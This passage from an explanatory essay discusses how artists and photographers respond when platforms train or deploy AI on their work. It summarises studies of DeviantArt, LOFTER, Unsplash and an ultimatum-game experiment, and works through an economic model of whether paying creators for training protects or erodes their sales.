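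Reversing the default within two days did not prevent the decline. Lin's data run to the end of 2023, so nearly all of the post-launch data come from after the reversal. Artists may have stopped trusting DeviantArt, or the generator may have bothered them more than the training did.

*When Adding is Subtracting* (NYU Stern, 2026), by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang, compares two visual arts sites and reports that creators became less active on the one that introduced an AI image generator and more active on the one that banned AI-generated art. According to Lin's summary, an earlier paper by the same three found that artists on the Chinese site LOFTER published 40 to 50 percent fewer works after it added a generator. Their output stayed down even after LOFTER removed the tool. If that is typical, a site can't regain its contributors' trust simply by dropping the policy, and a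 payment offered afterwards would have to overcome the same distrust.

The ban may have drawn artists from other sites, in which case part of the gain is a loss elsewhere. It was also a ban on AI pictures, and a site can ban those while still letting developers train on its members' work. According to NYU Stern, the creators worried most about being replaced, the low quality of AI work and copyright infringement. A licence fee addresses the copyright worry but not the quality of AI pictures, and it compensates for replacement only if it makes up for lost sales.

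### When people learn that they are training AI

Contributors can also change what they supply without supplying less. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing an unfair offer costs money because both players then get nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI.

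Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, and most chose not to read how the training would use those choices. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the AI. Those who read the explanation refused unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, a longer explanation had no more effect than a short one.

Reading the explanation was optional, so those who read it may already have cared more about fairness. But if the explanation did change their behaviour, they gave up money to influence what the AI learned. This is a small example of a problem that should worry developers, because data from informed contributors may differ from data from everyone else, and nobody can tell the two apart in the finished dataset.

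Most participants in the experiment agreed without reading and then behaved as though nobody had told them, which is another reason not to treat Shutterstock's 1 percent opt-out rate as consent. The Unsplash photographers also reacted more strongly after image generators became famous, although their pictures had been in the dataset for two years by then.

### A model in which payment costs creators their sales

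Payment can also change how a platform treats the people it pays. Luo and colleagues built an economic model of a stock library that sells two creators' pictures alongside pictures made by an AI it trained on their work. In the model, requiring the library to pay for training can leave the weaker creator with no sales, although her income rises.

In the model, customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with a weaker creator at one end and a stronger one at the other. To a customer, a creator's picture is worth its quality minus the distance between her style and the customer's taste. An AI picture can match anyone's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures, and pays each creator 30 percent of her sales.

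In one version of the rules, creators aren't paid for AI training and must allow it in order to sell on the platform. In the other, they can refuse, and the platform divides 30 percent of its AI revenue equally among those who agree. In both versions, a creator whose income doesn't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her.

Suppose the weaker creator's quality is 0.4 and the stronger one's is 0.8, measured in units of money. If the AI has no ability of its own, the quality of its pictures is the average of the two, 0.6. The platform charges 0.6 for them, which is what they are worth to every customer. Staying on the platform costs each creator 0.005 times her quality, so the weaker one must earn at least 0.002 to stay.

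Without payment for training, the weaker creator can earn that 0.002 only by selling pictures. At a price P, she sells to customers whose taste is within 0.4 − P of her style, and her income is:

0.3 × P × (0.4 − P)

The platform would like a high price, which pushes customers towards the AI, so it raises P until this income falls to 0.002, at a price of about 0.38. The weaker creator then sells to about 2 percent of customers, the stronger creator to 42 percent and the AI to 57 percent (rounded).

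The platform stops there because losing her would cut its profit from 0.456 to at most 0.112. Without her pictures, the AI would be worse and customers would have to work harder to get what they want from it. In effect, a creator with 2 percent of the customers holds down the price of everybody's pictures.

Once the platform pays for training, it can keep the weaker creator's data even if she has no customers. It therefore chooses the price P that earns the most from the stronger creator's pictures and the AI together. The platform gains P − 0.60 each time a customer buys the stronger creator's picture instead of an AI one, and the fraction of customers who would buy it is 0.80 − P. The product of the two is largest when P is 0.70. At that price, 10 percent of customers buy from the stronger creator and 90 percent buy AI pictures. Nobody buys from the weaker creator, because her pictures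 are worth at most 0.40.

| | Before AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 50% | 42% | 10% |
| Customers of the AI | – | 57% | 90% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
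| Stronger creator's income | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.102 |
| Platform's profit | 0.126 | 0.456 | 0.427 |
| Customers' gain | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.005 |

The general formulas in the paper give the same numbers. AI revenue is 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54. The creators receive 30 percent of it, or 0.162, and the weaker creator gets half of that, or 0.081. She sells no pictures, but she earns about 40 times what she did without payment for training and nine times what she earned before the AI existed.

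This comes at customers' expense. Their gain, which is what the pictures are worth to them beyond the price, almost disappears because the few who still buy from a creator pay 0.70 and the rest pay as much as the AI's pictures are worth to them. The AI is no better and no cheaper than before. The total of everyone's gains, minus the creators' costs, still rises by about 4 percent because more customers get pictures that suit them exactly.

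The platform would not choose to pay here, because paying reduces its profit by about 6 percent. It would pay if the creators' costs were about two and a half times as high, because it would then have to cut the price of their pictures much further to keep the weaker creator without paying her.

As the AI gets better, the difference between the two versions grows. If the AI had a quality of 0.2 before training on the creators' work, its pictures after training would match the stronger creator's quality of 0.8. With payment, both creators would lose all their customers and earn 0.12 each. Without payment, their sales and incomes would be the same as in the table, and the platform would keep all the extra AI revenue.

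### The assumptions that decide the result

In this model, a creator has power because she can take her training data with her if she leaves the platform. That is realistic where a licence must be renewed or the platform needs a steady supply of new pictures, but not at Reddit, whose licence is perpetual, or for datasets that Shutterstock has already delivered. Luo and colleagues accept that perpetual rights would weaken the platform's reason to protect creators' sales.

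In the worked example, perpetual rights would remove that reason entirely, because the platform could go on using both creators' work after they left. The platform keeps 0.60 from an unpaid AI picture. It would keep only 0.56, or 70 percent, from the stronger creator's picture, even at 0.80, the most anyone would pay. It would therefore price both creators out and pay neither. Compensation would not cause the creators to lose sales, because they would lose them anyway. The finding that compensation increases displacement is therefore least relevant to the people with the worst contracts.

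The model also has only two creators, and the platform needs both. At a real stock library with hundreds of thousands of contributors, no single departure matters, so the library has no reason to hold down prices to keep one photographer. Each creator in the model is therefore better understood as a large group that would leave together. The evidence from Unsplash doesn't suggest that contributors act together. Few of the affected photographers left, and those who stayed cut their uploads without any sign of coordination. Without a union or some other organisation, unpaid contributors probably have much less protection than the creators in the model.

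Customers lose from a payment rule partly because the platform must charge one price for everyone's pictures. To keep the weaker creator without paying her for training, it has to lower the price of the stronger creator's pictures too. If it could set separate prices, it would lower only the weaker creator's, and the stronger creator's customers would lose less from a payment rule.

The equal split matters mostly to the weaker creator. Under payment by contribution, she would get 0.054 and the stronger creator 0.129. She would still have no customers but would earn 27 times what she did without payment. She would risk earning too little to stay only if her pictures added little to the AI.

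An AI tool must be very hard to use before creators' sales recover. In the example, a paying platform would find it worthwhile to sell the weaker creator's pictures again only if the effort of writing prompts reduced the AI picture's value to customers by about 0.48, or four-fifths.

The model leaves out what creators gain from being seen. On DeviantArt, companies look for illustrators to hire and students build portfolios for art school. If people stopped seeing their pictures, creators would lose those chances, and a share of AI revenue might not make up for them. On Unsplash, where downloads are free, being seen is most of the reward. The model also doesn't let creators decide how much new work to make, and Luo and colleagues say that how payment would affect future production is an open question.

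### Whether developers would pay to keep contributors

Developers would have a good reason to pay if losing contributors made their models noticeably worse. The evidence so far suggests that the damage would be slow. Suppose a library of 6 million pictures, about the size of Unsplash, normally grows by 1 million a year, and every contributor cuts uploads by 40 percent. After three years it would hold 7.8 million pictures instead of 9 million, or 13 percent fewer. Because the old pictures would still be available for training, a developer might hardly notice the loss, except with new things such as this year's phones or clothes, where 40 percent of the material would be missing.

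It's risky, though, to assume the Unsplash result would hold if a site released its whole library. The 25,000 pictures were a tiny part of Unsplash's library, yet releasing them reduced the variety of new uploads by about 4 percent. A full release would affect more people, so the loss could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because contributors may mind less when they haven't been singled out. Neither study covers a site that released all its work at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

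Gans (2024) argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that people will probably keep contributing when AI is trained on their work. In his model, people contribute to something everyone can use, but hold back because they can rely on others to do the work. When AI can produce similar contributions, people have more reason to supply the ones that are harder to make, and overall quality rises. This is plausible for a site where people want the collection to be good. It fits photographers less well, since many upload to build a reputation. Affected photographers at Unsplash supplied less without making their pictures more novel. Stack Overflow's decline shows that the volume of contributions can collapse even if the people who stay are willing to do harder work.

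Even where the loss of contributions is serious, a single developer may lose money by preventing it. Suppose that paying a site's contributors $10m a year would maintain a supply of pictures worth $30m to the AI industry. If ten developers benefit equally, the pictures are worth $3m to each. A developer that paid the $10m alone would lose $7m a year, while its nine competitors would each gain $3m without paying. If all ten split the cost, each would gain $2m, but each would gain $3m if the others paid its share.

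This problem disappears when a developer can buy something its competitors can't collect themselves, such as unpublished footage or a newspaper's live feed. But when a developer pays for pictures and posts on an open site, its competitors can still take them for free unless the site blocks crawlers effectively, as Reddit is trying to do.

A developer could also pay selectively. Professional contributors to Unsplash reacted most strongly, so paying them first might recover a good part of the lost uploads at a fraction of the cost of paying everybody. Or it could commission the content it lacks, as Adobe did for its video generator. If it needs pictures of this year's phones, hiring ten photographers for a week may be cheaper than winning back thousands of people who stopped uploading.
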